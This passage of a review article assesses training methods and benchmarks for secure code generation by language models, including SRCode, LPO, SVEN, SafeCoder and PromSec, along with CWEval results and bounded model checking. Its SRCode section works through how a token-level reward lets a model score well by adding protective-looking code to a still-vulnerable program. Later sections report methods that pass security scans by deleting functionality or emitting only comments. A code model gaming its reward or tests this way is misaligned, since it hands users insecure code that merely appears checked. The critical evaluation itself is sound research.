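| Fine-tuning on DiSCo | 31.6 | 38.2 |
| Fine-tuning, then SimPO | 32.0 | 38.3 |
| Fine-tuning, then LPO | 11.4 | 38.9 |
| The same, without the final term | 8.0 | 27.4 |
| The same, without explanations | 12.2 | 18.8 |
| LPO without fine-tuning first | 12.1 | 35.5 |

Dropping the final term gave the lowest share of programs with findings but lowered the general coding score by 11.5 points. That run also used a smaller β and γ, so the missing term may not account for the whole drop.

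SimPO's results were almost the same as those of fine-tuning alone, while LPO cut the share of programs with findings by almost two-thirds. Hasan and colleagues credit LPO's focus on marked tokens. But they set β to 2 for SimPO and 10 for LPO, and they report that LPO needed a higher learning rate. SimPO may barely have changed the model, so stronger settings could explain part of LPO's advantage. SafeCoder compares training on marked tokens with training on every token, which is better evidence on whether this focus helps.

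### Security and code quality in Python

The headline result is a 19–40% reduction in security issues and a 3–10% improvement in code quality, both apparently in percentage points. Averaged over four models, the share of programs with findings fell by about 20 points on DiSCo's own test set and by 40 on SecurityEval. The table shows SecurityEval results and first-attempt MBXP scores, both in percent. MBXP is an extended version of the MBPP programming problems.

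| Model | Programs with findings: before → fine-tuning → LPO | MBXP: before → fine-tuning → LPO |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 56.0 → 29.3 → 20.9 | 42.8 → 57.5 → 57.2 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 55.6 → 31.1 → 15.6 | 36.1 → 44.3 → 40.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 54.6 → 27.4 → 14.7 | 32.5 → 45.5 → 42.1 |
| StarCoder2-7B | 56.3 → 31.6 → 11.4 | 42.1 → 47.5 → 44.9 |

Fine-tuning on GPT-4o's programs improved MBXP scores, but LPO then reversed part of that improvement. On HumanEval-X, LPO slightly raised three models' scores but lowered Mistral-7B's from 37.1% to 28.7%. Hasan and colleagues examined the errors and found that models sometimes wrote needlessly complex code for the sake of security.

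The security gains extended to weaknesses absent from the training data. When Hasan and colleagues trained StarCoder2-7B without any of the CWE entries that appear in SecurityEval, the share of its programs with security findings fell from 56.3% to 16.6%, compared with 11.4% after training on the full dataset. SafeCoder's results on unseen weaknesses were much less consistent. But the same tools, CodeQL and Bandit, were used to clean DiSCo's secure programs and to grade the trained models' output, and the security benchmarks did not test whether the programs worked.

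None of this shows safer buffer handling, because the training data and the tests are in Python. The most common findings in StarCoder2's programs were operating-system command injection and hard-coded passwords.

### SRCode: learning from repaired C and C++ functions

*Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (Quan, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced SRCode and tested it mainly on C and C++. Its dataset, PrimeVul+, starts with 3,289 functions from PrimeVul, the collection of real vulnerabilities that SecCoderX's reward model struggled to classify.

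1. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, receives a vulnerable function with its CWE entry and a description of the vulnerability. It repairs the function with as few edits as possible.
2. It reviews the repair for syntax errors and the original weakness. CodeQL scans the result, and people check a sample.
3. It turns the functions into three kinds of task: detecting a vulnerability, repairing one, and writing a secure function from a description.

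This produced 2,500 tasks covering 14 types of weakness. Supervised fine-tuning uses the detection and repair tasks, and reinforcement learning uses the writing tasks.

None of the steps tests whether a repaired function still works correctly. The writing tasks can also include detailed security hints. The published example names the CWE entry, asks for a "secure version" of the function and lists the null-pointer checks it should make. CWEval's standard prompts contain no such hints.

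### A bonus for protective tokens

During reinforcement learning, a teacher model reads each program that the code model writes. The teacher is Qwen3-Coder-480B, which has nearly 70 times as many parameters as the largest model Quan and colleagues trained. It lists the tokens that belong to protective code, such as a safe function or a bounds check, and judges whether the program contains a vulnerability. Each token *j* then gets a reward:

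bonusⱼ = α if the token is in T, otherwise 0

penaltyⱼ = g ÷ L if the program is vulnerable, otherwise 0

rewardⱼ = baseⱼ + bonusⱼ + penaltyⱼ

T is the set of tokens the teacher lists, and L is the number of tokens in the program. The number g is zero or negative and reflects how many vulnerabilities the program has and how serious they are. The base reward comes from a separate reward model. Quan and colleagues set α to 0.2 and capped the penalty at 0.2.

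They spread the penalty over the whole program because vulnerabilities often come from missing code, such as an absent check, which leaves no single token to penalize. LPO has the same difficulty with repairs that only add code.

Here are three hypothetical 100-token programs, leaving out the base reward and assuming that the cap applies to the program as a whole:

| Program | Tokens in T | Total bonus | Total penalty | Sum |
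|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits the copy to the size of the buffer | 5 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Copies without a limit | 0 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Copies without a limit but checks for null pointers | 5 | 1.0 | −0.2 | 0.8 |

The third program can still overflow, but it scores almost as well as the first. With these settings, a model can gain more by adding code that looks protective than by removing the vulnerability. The teacher also lists tokens as text, without their positions, so a name such as `size` may receive the bonus wherever it appears.

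The training algorithm is PPO, which, unlike GRPO, calculates a separate advantage for each token. A second network, V, estimates the reward still to come at each point in the program:

δⱼ = rewardⱼ + γ × V(j + 1) − V(j)

advantageⱼ = δⱼ + γλ × δⱼ₊₁ + (γλ)² × δⱼ₊₂ + …

Here γ is a discount between 0 and 1, not SimPO's margin, and λ is a second constant in the same range. Suppose V is zero throughout, γλ is 0.9, and the only reward is a bonus of 0.2 for `snprintf`. That token's advantage is 0.2, the previous token's is 0.18, and the advantage ten tokens earlier is 0.07. Later tokens have an advantage of 0. Training therefore reinforces the safe call most strongly, and the code leading up to it less strongly.

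PPO also limits how much one update can change a token's probability. Quan and colleagues acknowledge that this limit can weaken the signal for the most important tokens.

### Five more programs out of 52

The table compares joint pass rates on CWEval's C and C++ tasks. Every row except the last is for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The program counts are calculated from the published rates.

| Training | Joint pass rate (%) | Programs out of 52 |
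|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9 | 15 |
| Ordinary PPO | 26.9 | 14 |
| Fine-tuning on PrimeVul+ | 32.7 | 17 |
| Fine-tuning, then ordinary PPO | 30.8 | 16 |
| PPO with token rewards, no fine-tuning | 34.6 | 18 |
| SRCode (fine-tuning, then PPO with token rewards) | 38.5 | 20 |
| PurpCode, 14-billion-parameter model | 25.0 | 13 |

CWEval has 52 tasks in C or C++, including the 11 memory tasks. Apart from rounding, every rate in the table corresponds to a whole number of those 52 tasks, so SRCode's gain of 9.6 percentage points is five programs.

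That is too few to rule out chance. Even if SRCode solved five new tasks and lost none, an exact sign test would give a p-value of 0.06. Quan and colleagues report using 64 samples to estimate first-attempt scores, but their formula counts only the first program for each task. The scores also all correspond to whole numbers of tasks, which would rarely happen with averages over 64 samples. If the scores do come from single attempts, another run could easily change the number of tasks solved by a few.

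DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B also improved from 13 programs to 17, and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B from 11 to 12. The total across all three models rose from 39 to 49 out of 156. General coding ability did not decline, as scores on harder versions of HumanEval and MBPP stayed level or rose by up to 3.6 points.

PurpCode's result is weak evidence of how the two methods compare, because Liu and colleagues trained it on Python. Quan and colleagues also give no score for the 14-billion-parameter model before PurpCode training, so its score of 13 programs could be an improvement or a decline.

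The best comparison for the token rewards is between SRCode (20 programs) and fine-tuning followed by ordinary PPO (16 programs). But ordinary PPO doesn't use the teacher's judgement, so some of the difference may come from having a much larger model check every program, rather than from applying its feedback to individual tokens. A run in which the teacher gave each program a single score would have separated the two effects.

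Quan and colleagues illustrate the benefit of token rewards with a CWEval task on out-of-bounds reads. The function has to convert text to an array index and return −1 if the text is invalid or the index is out of range. The model trained with ordinary PPO wrote code that prints an error message and ends the program, while SRCode's model wrote code that returns −1. Quan and colleagues point out that ending the program could let an attacker shut down a service. But both versions reject negative indexes and those past the end of the array, so the example shows SRCode following the specification more closely, not preventing an out-of-bounds read.

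### Opposite results from two benchmarks

Quan and colleagues also trained the same three models on SafeCoder's data and on DiSCo. The table shows how many of CWEval's 52 C and C++ tasks each model passed, next to its pass rate on CyberSecEval's instruct prompts.

| Training | Qwen 3B: CWEval tasks | Qwen 3B: CyberSecEval | Qwen 7B: CWEval tasks | Qwen 7B: CyberSecEval | DeepSeek 6.7B: CWEval tasks | DeepSeek 6.7B: CyberSecEval |
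|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 60.9% | 15 | 61.9% | 13 | 57.9% |
| DiSCo | 8 | 58.4% | 12 | 57.9% | 11 | 57.4% |
| SafeCoder | 7 | 65.8% | 10 | 70.8% | 12 | 72.3% |
| SRCode | 12 | 65.4% | 20 | 74.8% | 17 | 73.8% |

SafeCoder training raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's CyberSecEval score from 61.9% to 70.8% but cut its joint pass rate from 28.9% to 19.2% (from 15 programs to 10). The other two models' scores changed in the same directions, although DeepSeek's joint passes fell by only one program. A developer using only CyberSecEval would conclude that SafeCoder had made all three models better at secure coding.

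The most likely explanation for the drop is that the models wrote fewer working programs, as Wu and colleagues found after SafeCoder training. Quan and colleagues do not report functional pass rates for these tasks, so some of the drop could also come from programs that still worked but failed the security tests.

*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) found the same pattern in a much broader comparison of 66 techniques for improving generated code. Those aimed at security reduced analyser findings far more often than they raised the share of programs that were both functional and secure.

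DiSCo's Python examples did not help with C and C++, and all three models passed fewer tasks after training on them. This may not be evidence against LPO, because Quan and colleagues do not say whether the models were trained with LPO or only fine-tuned.

### Mistakes that are not in one place

A third method, Tree-like Self-Play, shows how focusing on a few tokens can fail. *Learn from Your Mistakes* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from 1,353 repaired C and C++ functions. A language model marks points where a less careful programmer might have introduced a flaw, such as just before the name of a copying function. An earlier version of the code model writes a continuation from each point. The code model is then trained to favor the repaired function over that continuation, using a formula close to DPO's. The procedure does not check whether the continuation is vulnerable, so it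 can train the model against secure code.

A language model counted the vulnerabilities in the C and C++ programs, because compiling so many was impractical. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the count fell from 106 to 57, but no test checked whether the C programs worked. The paper also gives the same counts for a separate test in Python, JavaScript, Go and Ruby, so it is unclear which languages the counts describe.

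In Chen and colleagues' example, the unsafe choice is `strcpy(dest, src)` and the secure one is `strncpy(dest, src, sizeof(dest)-1)`. Choosing the right function is only part of the fix, because the second call's safety also depends on the surrounding code. It sets the wrong limit if `dest` is a pointer, and it may need another line to add the terminator.

Chen and colleagues found that their method worked well when the unsafe choice and its effect were close together in the code. It did worse on out-of-bounds reads (CWE-125), use after free (CWE-416) and unchecked return values that lead to null-pointer errors (CWE-690), where many harmless-looking lines can separate the two. In a use-after-free error, for example, the call that releases the memory and the line that reads it may each look correct, but the code is unsafe because the read comes after the release.

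## Independent re-tests of security-trained models

Most of the results so far come from the researchers who developed each method, and many of those researchers measured security on one set of prompts and functionality on another. Dai, Xu and Tao (2026) measured both on the same programs in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation*, which first appeared in 2025 as *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*.

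The re-test covered SVEN, SafeCoder and two methods that leave the model's weights unchanged, constrained decoding and PromSec. Constrained decoding, from the paper that introduced the CodeGuard+ benchmark, steers the choice of each token towards code that meets given security conditions. This method also adds advice such as "use snprintf" to the prompt. PromSec scans the model's code, has a second neural network repair any flaws, and asks the original model to turn the repaired code into a better prompt. It repeats these steps until the scanner finds no flaws.

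The 2,341 tasks are all in Python, so the results do not cover C or C++, the languages of more than half of SVEN's training pairs. They therefore cannot show whether the model learned to check array bounds. About half of the tasks come from BigCodeBench, a general programming benchmark with functional tests. The rest come from *SECODEPLT* and lacked functional tests, so a language model wrote inputs for them, and SECODEPLT's reference solutions supplied the expected outputs.

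### Three analysers, three verdicts

Dai and colleagues scanned every program with the static analysers CodeQL, Bandit and Bearer. On BigCodeBench, CodeQL classified nearly 100% of programs as secure for every model, with or without a security method, which left almost no room for improvement. The other two tools reported far more flaws. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B trained with SafeCoder, CodeQL classified 99% of programs as secure, Bandit 75% and Bearer 65%.

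The researchers read a sample of 44 programs that Mistral-7B wrote with SVEN to find out which tool was right. Their published counts add up to only 42 programs, of which 21 were vulnerable. They also asked two large language models to judge the same code.

| Judge | Vulnerable programs flagged (of 21) | Secure programs flagged (of 21) |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 2 | 0 |
| Bandit | 3 | 2 |
| Bearer | 9 | 6 |
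| Qwen2.5-72B | 20 | 18 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 21 | 21 |

Dai and colleagues left the language models out of the final scores because they flagged almost everything, and counted a program as secure only if none of the three analysers reported a flaw. That rule is stricter than using CodeQL alone but still unreliable. Together, the analysers found at most 14 of the 21 vulnerable programs (fewer if any two flagged the same one), and they also flagged at least six secure ones.

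Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a flaw. In one example of a vulnerability that CodeQL missed, a function runs a backup script without checking it for malicious commands. But the task was to run the script the user provides, so it is debatable whether this is a flaw.

### Which improvements disappeared

Besides the joint pass rate, Dai and colleagues used a measure of their own, SAFE, which gives partial credit for function:

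SAFE@k = average over k programs of security × (e^share − 1) ÷ (e − 1)

Security is 1 if the analysers find nothing and 0 otherwise. The share is the fraction of functional tests the program passes, and e is about 2.718. A secure program scores 1 if it passes every test, 0.65 if it passes three-quarters of them and 0.38 if it passes half. The exponential makes the score fall faster than the share.

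On BigCodeBench, SVEN and SafeCoder generally lowered both measures, in some cases by more than half, though SafeCoder made no detectable difference to Qwen2.5-Coder. Constrained decoding raised both measures for CodeLlama and Mistral, but the researchers assisted it in two ways. They chose its security conditions from the flaws that analysers had already found in the original model's code. They also corrected indentation errors in most of the programs it produced with those two models, which might not have run otherwise.

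PromSec also works with commercial models. The table shows its effect on BigCodeBench, in percent.

| Measure | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before → after | GPT-4o, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Secure according to CodeQL | 99 → 99 | 99 → 99 |
| Secure according to Bearer | 64 → 73 | 64 → 69 |
| Secure according to Bandit | 75 → 85 | 75 → 75 |
| Functional pass rate | 51 → 32 | 60 → 46 |
| Joint pass rate | 32 → 24 | 38 → 36 |
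| SAFE | 44 → 38 | 48 → 48 |

PromSec narrowed GPT-4o's functionality-security gap from 23 points to 11. If it had done this by fixing vulnerabilities in working programs, the joint pass rate would have risen by about 12 points. The rate fell slightly, so PromSec appears to have broken vulnerable programs more often than it fixed them.

The results on the *SECODEPLT* tasks are less informative. Almost no method improved either measure, but even GPT-4o passed every functional test on only 9% of these tasks. Yao and colleagues, who developed REAL, reported 30% for an untrained 7-billion-parameter model on tasks from the same benchmark. The automatically written tests may therefore check details that the prompts do not specify.

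### Deleted code and nonsense

Dai and colleagues looked for programs that worked but had a flaw before a security method was applied, and that had no findings but no longer worked afterwards. They read all 183 such cases for DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite on BigCodeBench. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| What had happened | SVEN | SafeCoder | Constrained decoding | PromSec |
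|---|---|---|---|---|
| The risky code was gone | 52 | 12 | 21 | 58 |
| The output was nonsense, such as one word repeated | 6 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| The code did something unrelated | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| A flaw remained, but the analysers missed it | 2 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Imports or other parts were missing | 9 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 69 | 20 | 31 | 63 |

In nearly four out of five cases, constrained decoding removed the flaw by leaving out the functionality the task asked for. For example, one task asked for a function that creates text files and writes a random digit in each. The model wrote the imports and the function's first line but none of the code that creates the files.

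SVEN and SafeCoder also broke code that was already secure. Among BigCodeBench programs that originally worked and had no findings, between 34% and 72% stopped working with SVEN, depending on the model, and between 21% and 84% with SafeCoder. These figures somewhat overstate the harm because they include programs that might have failed on another attempt without either method, and leave out programs that started working. The joint pass rate counts changes in both directions.

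SVEN's original security rate could not reveal this problem. Fu, Baker and colleagues (2024) point out in *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* that the rate is the share of distinct compiling programs that are secure. If a model writes the same vulnerable program nine times and a secure one once, the rate is 50%, although nine answers in ten are vulnerable. They also show an answer from a SVEN-trained model that contains only comments but counts as secure. *DeepGuard* (2026), which introduces a later method, still reports this rate for comparison with SVEN but warns that it can reward trivial code.

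### An audit with unit tests

*How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, January 2026) audits SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec using CodeSecEval, a Python benchmark whose unit tests check both function and security. The main comparison used 67 code-completion tasks with ten answers each. The table gives percentages of the total number of answers expected, so an empty answer counts as a failure.

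| Result | SVEN | SafeCoder | PromSec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model produced code | 79.4 | 73.4 | 100 |
| Secure according to CodeQL | 66.3 | 64.8 | 98.5 |
| Secure according to Bandit | 61.2 | 54.6 | 80.7 |
| Secure according to GPT-4o | 7.0 | 10.1 | 20.6 |
| Code did not work | 46.0 | 37.0 | 60.0 |
| Passed the unit tests for function and security | 5.8 | 3.0 | 13.3 |

CodeQL classified 66.3% of SVEN's answers as secure, but only 5.8% passed the unit tests for both functionality and security. This criterion is strict, because one failed test of either kind rules a program out. The audit also reports that 7.0% of SVEN's answers passed the unit tests and satisfied CodeQL, Bandit and GPT-4o. That figure must be a mistake, because adding conditions cannot increase the number of programs that pass.

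Tessa and colleagues conclude that static analysers overestimate security by 7 to 21 times. That ratio combines vulnerabilities the analysers missed with programs that do not work, in which the analysers may have been right to find nothing dangerous. It therefore shows how misleading a scan is as a measure of useful code, but it is a much weaker guide to how many vulnerabilities the scan missed.

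These figures also don't show that security training caused the failures, because the comparison includes no models without security training. The models behind SVEN are also old and weak. The largest solved only 18.6% of *HumanEval* problems on the first attempt before SVEN was applied. Dai and colleagues compared each method with the original model, so their study is better evidence of harm.

The audit also found that rewording a prompt can weaken the protection these methods provide. In a later position paper, *The Iceberg of Pitfalls in LLM-Based Secure Code Generation* (2026), the same group argues that published gains cannot be compared because each method uses different data and analysers.

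### Tests that check the wrong thing

Running the programs avoids many of the analysers' errors, but security tests can also be faulty. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (October 2026), Wu, Ge and colleagues examined how other benchmarks classify programs as secure. The first author also led the work on SecCoderX.

One of the tests they inspected, from a set of Python tasks called SALLM, is for a program that deletes files. The test checks for the expected error message but not whether the protected file still exists. A program that deletes the file and then prints the message would pass, while one that protects the file but words its message differently could fail.

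Another benchmark, SusVibes, builds its tests from past security fixes in Python projects. One test checks whether the code calls a particular protective function, so an equally safe solution that works another way could fail. SusVibes' developers say they revised tests to reduce this problem. BaxBench and CWEval did better on this point. BaxBench's tests for a file-conversion task check whether secrets leak and whether files on the server change. A CWEval test for unsafe file paths creates real files, runs the program and checks what it returns.

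The worst examples came from CVE-Factory, a collection of reproducible vulnerabilities that supplied most of the tasks in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*. Many of its security tests search the source code for a keyword or an error message, and some never load the program. Adding a single comment made one test pass. An equivalent test for the greeting program would search for the word `fgets`. It would pass a program that calls `gets` below a comment reading "fgets is safer", and fail one that uses `getline`.

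Wu, Ge and colleagues therefore had a coding agent draft new tests and security experts review them. Each security test must fail on the vulnerable code and pass on the fixed code. It must also fail when the whole fix is pasted into the vulnerable code as comments, which exposes any test that only checks the source text.

They then submitted an empty solution to each of 762 candidate tasks. It failed both kinds of test in 754 of them, because a security test that cannot run counts as failed. In most of the other eight, the service could not start without the missing code, so the attacks had no target and the security tests passed. The researchers dropped those tasks. Whether a program that does nothing passes as secure therefore depends partly on how the tests are built, and careful design prevents most such cases.

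The review describes selected tests, and its authors were introducing a competing benchmark. It does not show how common these faults are or how much any published score would change without them.

A well-built test can still cover too little. In *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) let models revise Python programs using one set of tests, then graded the results with a hidden set that used different kinds of input and attack. Some programs passed every visible test but failed the hidden ones.

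### All or nothing, or partial credit

Researchers also have to decide how to score a program that almost works. Here are four hypothetical versions of the greeting program, all memory-safe. Each is run through four functional tests, which each enter a different name. The Effective Safety Rate (ESR) is the measure from the SecCoderX paper.

| Program | Tests passed | Joint pass | ESR | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
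| Uses `fgets` and removes the newline | 4 of 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The same, but mishandles one unusual name | 3 of 4 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Always prints "Hello, Alexandria" | 1 of 4 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Uses `fgets` but keeps the newline | 0 of 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

Dai and colleagues argue for partial credit because a developer can finish a nearly correct program with little effort, so scoring it the same as an empty file discards information. Partial credit also helps when tasks are so hard that few programs pass every test. On the *SECODEPLT* tasks, GPT-4o's joint pass rate was only 4%, which leaves little room to detect a decline.

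The last two programs show that the share of tests passed is a poor measure of how close a program is to working. The program with the stray newline needs only two more lines but scores zero, while the one that ignores its input gets partial credit because one test happens to use the right name.

Security test results are also harder to interpret when a program does not work properly. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, 40 of 2,700 attempts passed the security tests but failed the functional ones. Wu, Ge and colleagues note that one cannot tell from the results alone whether those programs were secure or had failed in a way that kept the attacks from reaching a vulnerability. The joint pass rate counts these programs as failures, which is the safer choice when judging whether code is ready to use.

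Liang and colleagues use the joint pass rate as their main result and also report SAFE. For SAFE, they require a program to pass security tests, whereas Dai and colleagues require a clean scan, so the two groups' SAFE scores are not comparable.

Neither measure shows why a score changed. A SAFE score of 0.38 could mean that 38% of the programs score perfectly and the rest score zero, or that every program is secure and passes half its tests. In *False Security Confidence in Benign LLM Code Generation*, Ren (2026) proposes measuring the conditional vulnerability rate, the share of working programs that are vulnerable. Ren advises always reporting it with the functional pass rate.

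## How secure the C code of recent models is

Most of the training experiments used models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, but many programmers rely on far larger ones. Researchers have measured the security of the larger models' code in two main ways. Attack tests run each program on a few hostile inputs, while formal verification searches for any input that could cause an error and reports far more flaws.

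### Thirty-two models on CWEval

Santos de Moura and colleagues published their comparison of 32 models on CWEval in October 2026. The models come from Google, OpenAI and five developers of open-weight models, with three successive generations from each. Every model answered each of the 119 tasks 100 times, which produced 380,800 programs.

The functionality-security gap of the newest flagship models, with one attempt per task, ranged from 13 percentage points (GPT-5.6 Sol) to 28 (Gemini 3.1 Pro). The table shows how much the gap changed from each family's first flagship to its newest.

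| Family | Flagships compared | Change with one attempt (points) | Change with 50 attempts (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o → GPT-5.6 Sol | −17.5 | −14.8 |
| DeepSeek | V3 → V4 Pro | −9.4 | −16.0 |
| MiniMax | M2.1 → M3 | −5.6 | −8.5 |
| Qwen | Qwen 3 → Qwen 3.5 | −5.0 | −3.3 (not significant) |
| Z.ai | GLM 4.5 → GLM 5.2 | −4.6 | −7.7 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 → Kimi K2.7 Code | −3.7 | Not significant |
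| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro → Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.7 (not significant) | −10.7 |

Every model family narrowed the gap significantly on at least one of the two measures, but none closed it. Progress was uneven. GPT-5, OpenAI's middle generation, had a gap of about 10 points, slightly narrower than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

With one attempt, Google's models improved greatly between Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The functional pass rate rose from 69% to 94% and the joint pass rate from 38% to 66%. The gap between the two rates barely changed because both rose by about the same amount, but the share of working programs that failed the security tests fell from about 45% to 30%.

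Some developers offer a smaller, cheaper model alongside the flagship. The two models' gaps differed significantly in nine of 22 comparisons, and the smaller model had the wider gap in eight of those nine. The exception was Gemini 3.7 Flash, whose gap was about 5 points narrower than Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

### "Smarter, but not safer"

Cannavale and colleagues had already tested four versions each of GPT, Claude Sonnet and Llama on the same benchmark. They collected ten programs per task and based their main results on ten attempts.

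| Newest model tested | Joint pass rate, ten attempts | Gap, ten attempts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 81.5% | 10.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% | 17.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 64% | 25.2 |

These gaps look narrower partly because each model had ten attempts. With one attempt, the gap in the GPT family fell from 36.0 to 14.4 points. Santos de Moura and colleagues measured a similar fall, from 30 to 13 points, for a slightly different set of GPT models.

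*Smarter, but Not Safer* reports more improvement than its title suggests. Cannavale and colleagues call the improvement in GPT and Claude marginal, at about 5 points, but that figure compares only the first and second versions. By the fourth version, the gap had narrowed by 22 points for GPT and 13 for Claude Sonnet. The researchers also ran GPT-5.2 with its reasoning switched off to make it comparable with older models, which may understate its performance in normal use.

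Only Llama showed no significant change, and Cannavale and colleagues concluded that open-weight models were stagnating. But Llama was the only open-weight family they tested. The larger study contradicts their conclusion, since all five of its open-weight families improved.

Neither study covers Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2, the GPT-6 models or Gemini 4. The newest Claude models may do much better than Sonnet 4.5. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a gap of only 3.5 points when Al Mamun and Uddin tested it on CWEval, but newer models may have seen the tasks in training.

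Scores also depend heavily on the tasks. SecurityBrief UK reports on a study by Ilya Kabanov, funded by the security company Checkmarx, that gave four models 200 tasks from two established benchmarks. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 83% to 95% of the tasks, but only 24% to 36% of the answers both worked and avoided the flaw that the task targeted. By contrast, Gemini 3.1 Pro's joint pass rate on CWEval was 66%.

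### What the developers publish

Developers could run such tests themselves and publish the results with each release, as Meta did for Llama 3 with CyberSecEval. Cannavale and colleagues found little of this kind in the release documents for two of the later models they tested. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.2 mainly reported benchmarks of whether the model can complete programming tasks. Meta's model card for Llama 4 described efforts to stop the model from helping with catastrophic cyberattacks, which do not address whether the model's own code is secure. Two documents are too few to show what the whole industry publishes.

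Both research groups want developers to report secure-coding results for every new version. Santos de Moura and colleagues recommend publishing the joint pass rate and the gap, and comparing each new model with its predecessor on every type of weakness. An overall score can hide a decline on one type of weakness. For example, OpenAI's gap narrowed more than any other family's when models had one attempt, but its newest models did worse than its first ones on out-of-bounds reads.

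### Why C did worst but its memory tasks did best

Santos de Moura and colleagues report three results about C that seem to conflict:

- C had the highest conditional vulnerability rate of the five main languages in 27 of the 32 models.
- The C tasks devoted to memory safety had the lowest rate in every model, below all five languages.
- Some of the newest proprietary models did worse than earlier ones on out-of-bounds reads (CWE-125) and integer overflow (CWE-190).

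The first two results come from different tasks. For C, the ranking of languages uses only CWEval's 20 core tasks and leaves out the 11 about memory. Among the core tasks, C improved least on path traversal, in which a program opens files it should not, and on cross-site scripting, in which text from one user runs as code in another user's browser.

In one cross-site scripting task, insecure C programs insert a username into a web page with `strcat(message, username)` without first neutralising characters that a browser would treat as code. Python and Go can neutralise them with a single library call, but in C the model has to write the function itself. Every working C program that Gemini 3.7 Flash wrote for cross-site scripting was insecure, although the model very rarely made the mistake in Python and Go. The same `strcat` call could also overflow `message` if the buffer were too small,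 but that is not the weakness this task is about.

The third result is consistent with the second because so few tasks test for each weakness. Suppose a model writes working code for all 11 memory tasks, but always makes the same mistake in one of them and makes none in the others. Its rate for the weakness in that one task is 100%, but its rate for all the memory tasks is 1 ÷ 11, or 9%, which could be well below its rate for the core C tasks. CWE-125 and CWE-190 presumably belong to the memory set, since both are typical of C.

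The table shows the percentage of working programs that failed the security tests, as reported by Cannavale and colleagues for GPT and Claude models.

| Model | Out-of-bounds read (CWE-125) | Integer overflow (CWE-190) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100 | 0 |
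| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 0 |

The decline in out-of-bounds reads is probably real for the tasks tested, because it appears in two families and persists in later versions. Santos de Moura and colleagues also found it in OpenAI's newest models. They found that Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest integer-overflow rate of the newest models, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate had been almost zero.

Cannavale and colleagues attribute newer models' worse results on out-of-bounds reads to their writing more complex code, such as elaborate pointer arithmetic, where older models wrote cautious code. That explanation does not fit very well with the CWEval task on out-of-bounds reads that Quan and colleagues describe. The task is to convert text to an array index, which hardly needs pointer arithmetic. The newer models might instead be mishandling one unusual kind of input.

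The low overall rate on memory tasks is encouraging, but it comes from short functions with precise descriptions. Other benchmarks do not have many more memory tasks. Wu and colleagues' *Last Secure Code Benchmark* includes 150 scenarios. Of these, 24 concern memory errors or integer overflow, and only three of the 24 target out-of-bounds writes.

*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) tests newer models in a more realistic setting. Five coding agents, including ones based on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, wrote C and C++ code inside existing projects. All five scored lower on memory safety when the surrounding code was insecure than when it was secure. Copilot had shown the same tendency in 2021. A model that does well on isolated functions may therefore still write unsafe code in an old C project full of unchecked copies.

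### Searching all inputs at once

Formal verification uses mathematics to cover every possible input, not just those that a tester thought of. One form of it, bounded model checking, works in four steps:

1. The tool replaces each loop with a fixed number of copies of its body. The bound, k, limits how far into the program's execution the check goes.
2. It translates the program into a logical formula in which the inputs are unknowns.
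3. It adds the condition that an error occurs at some step, such as a write past the end of an array.
4. A solver searches for values that make the whole formula true. If it finds some, they are a counterexample, an input that causes the error. If none exist, the program has no such error within the bound.

The formula has this form:

I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (¬φ(s₀) ∨ … ∨ ¬φ(sₖ))

Each s is a state of the program, meaning its current position and the values of all its variables. I(s₀) is true if s₀ is a valid starting state. T is true if the program can go from one state to the next in one step, and φ is true if a state is safe. The symbols ∧, ∨ and ¬ mean "and", "or" and "not".

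The bound matters in a case like this one:

```c
char name[16];
for (int i = 0; i <= 16; i++) name[i] = 'x';
```

The first 16 passes through the loop fill positions 0 to 15, and the seventeenth writes out of bounds, to position 16. A check that covers only 16 passes misses the error.

### 331,000 C programs

In *How secure is AI-generated Code*, Tihanyi, Bisztray and colleagues (2024) applied this technique to C programs from nine models. Each prompt asked for a program of at least 50 lines on a random topic in a random style, such as an "excited" QR code reader. In an earlier study, they had unrolled each loop only once and found flaws in 51.24% of 112,000 programs by GPT-3.5-turbo. This time, their tool, ESBMC, kept unrolling loops further until it had an answer or 500 seconds had passed.

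The models produced 331,000 programs that compiled, and 310,531 remained after the researchers removed near-duplicates.

| Result | Share of programs |
|---|---|
| At least one counterexample found | 62.07% |
| Proved free of the errors that ESBMC checks for | 8.27% |
| No answer within the time limit | 26.99% |
| ESBMC could not process the program | 2.67% |

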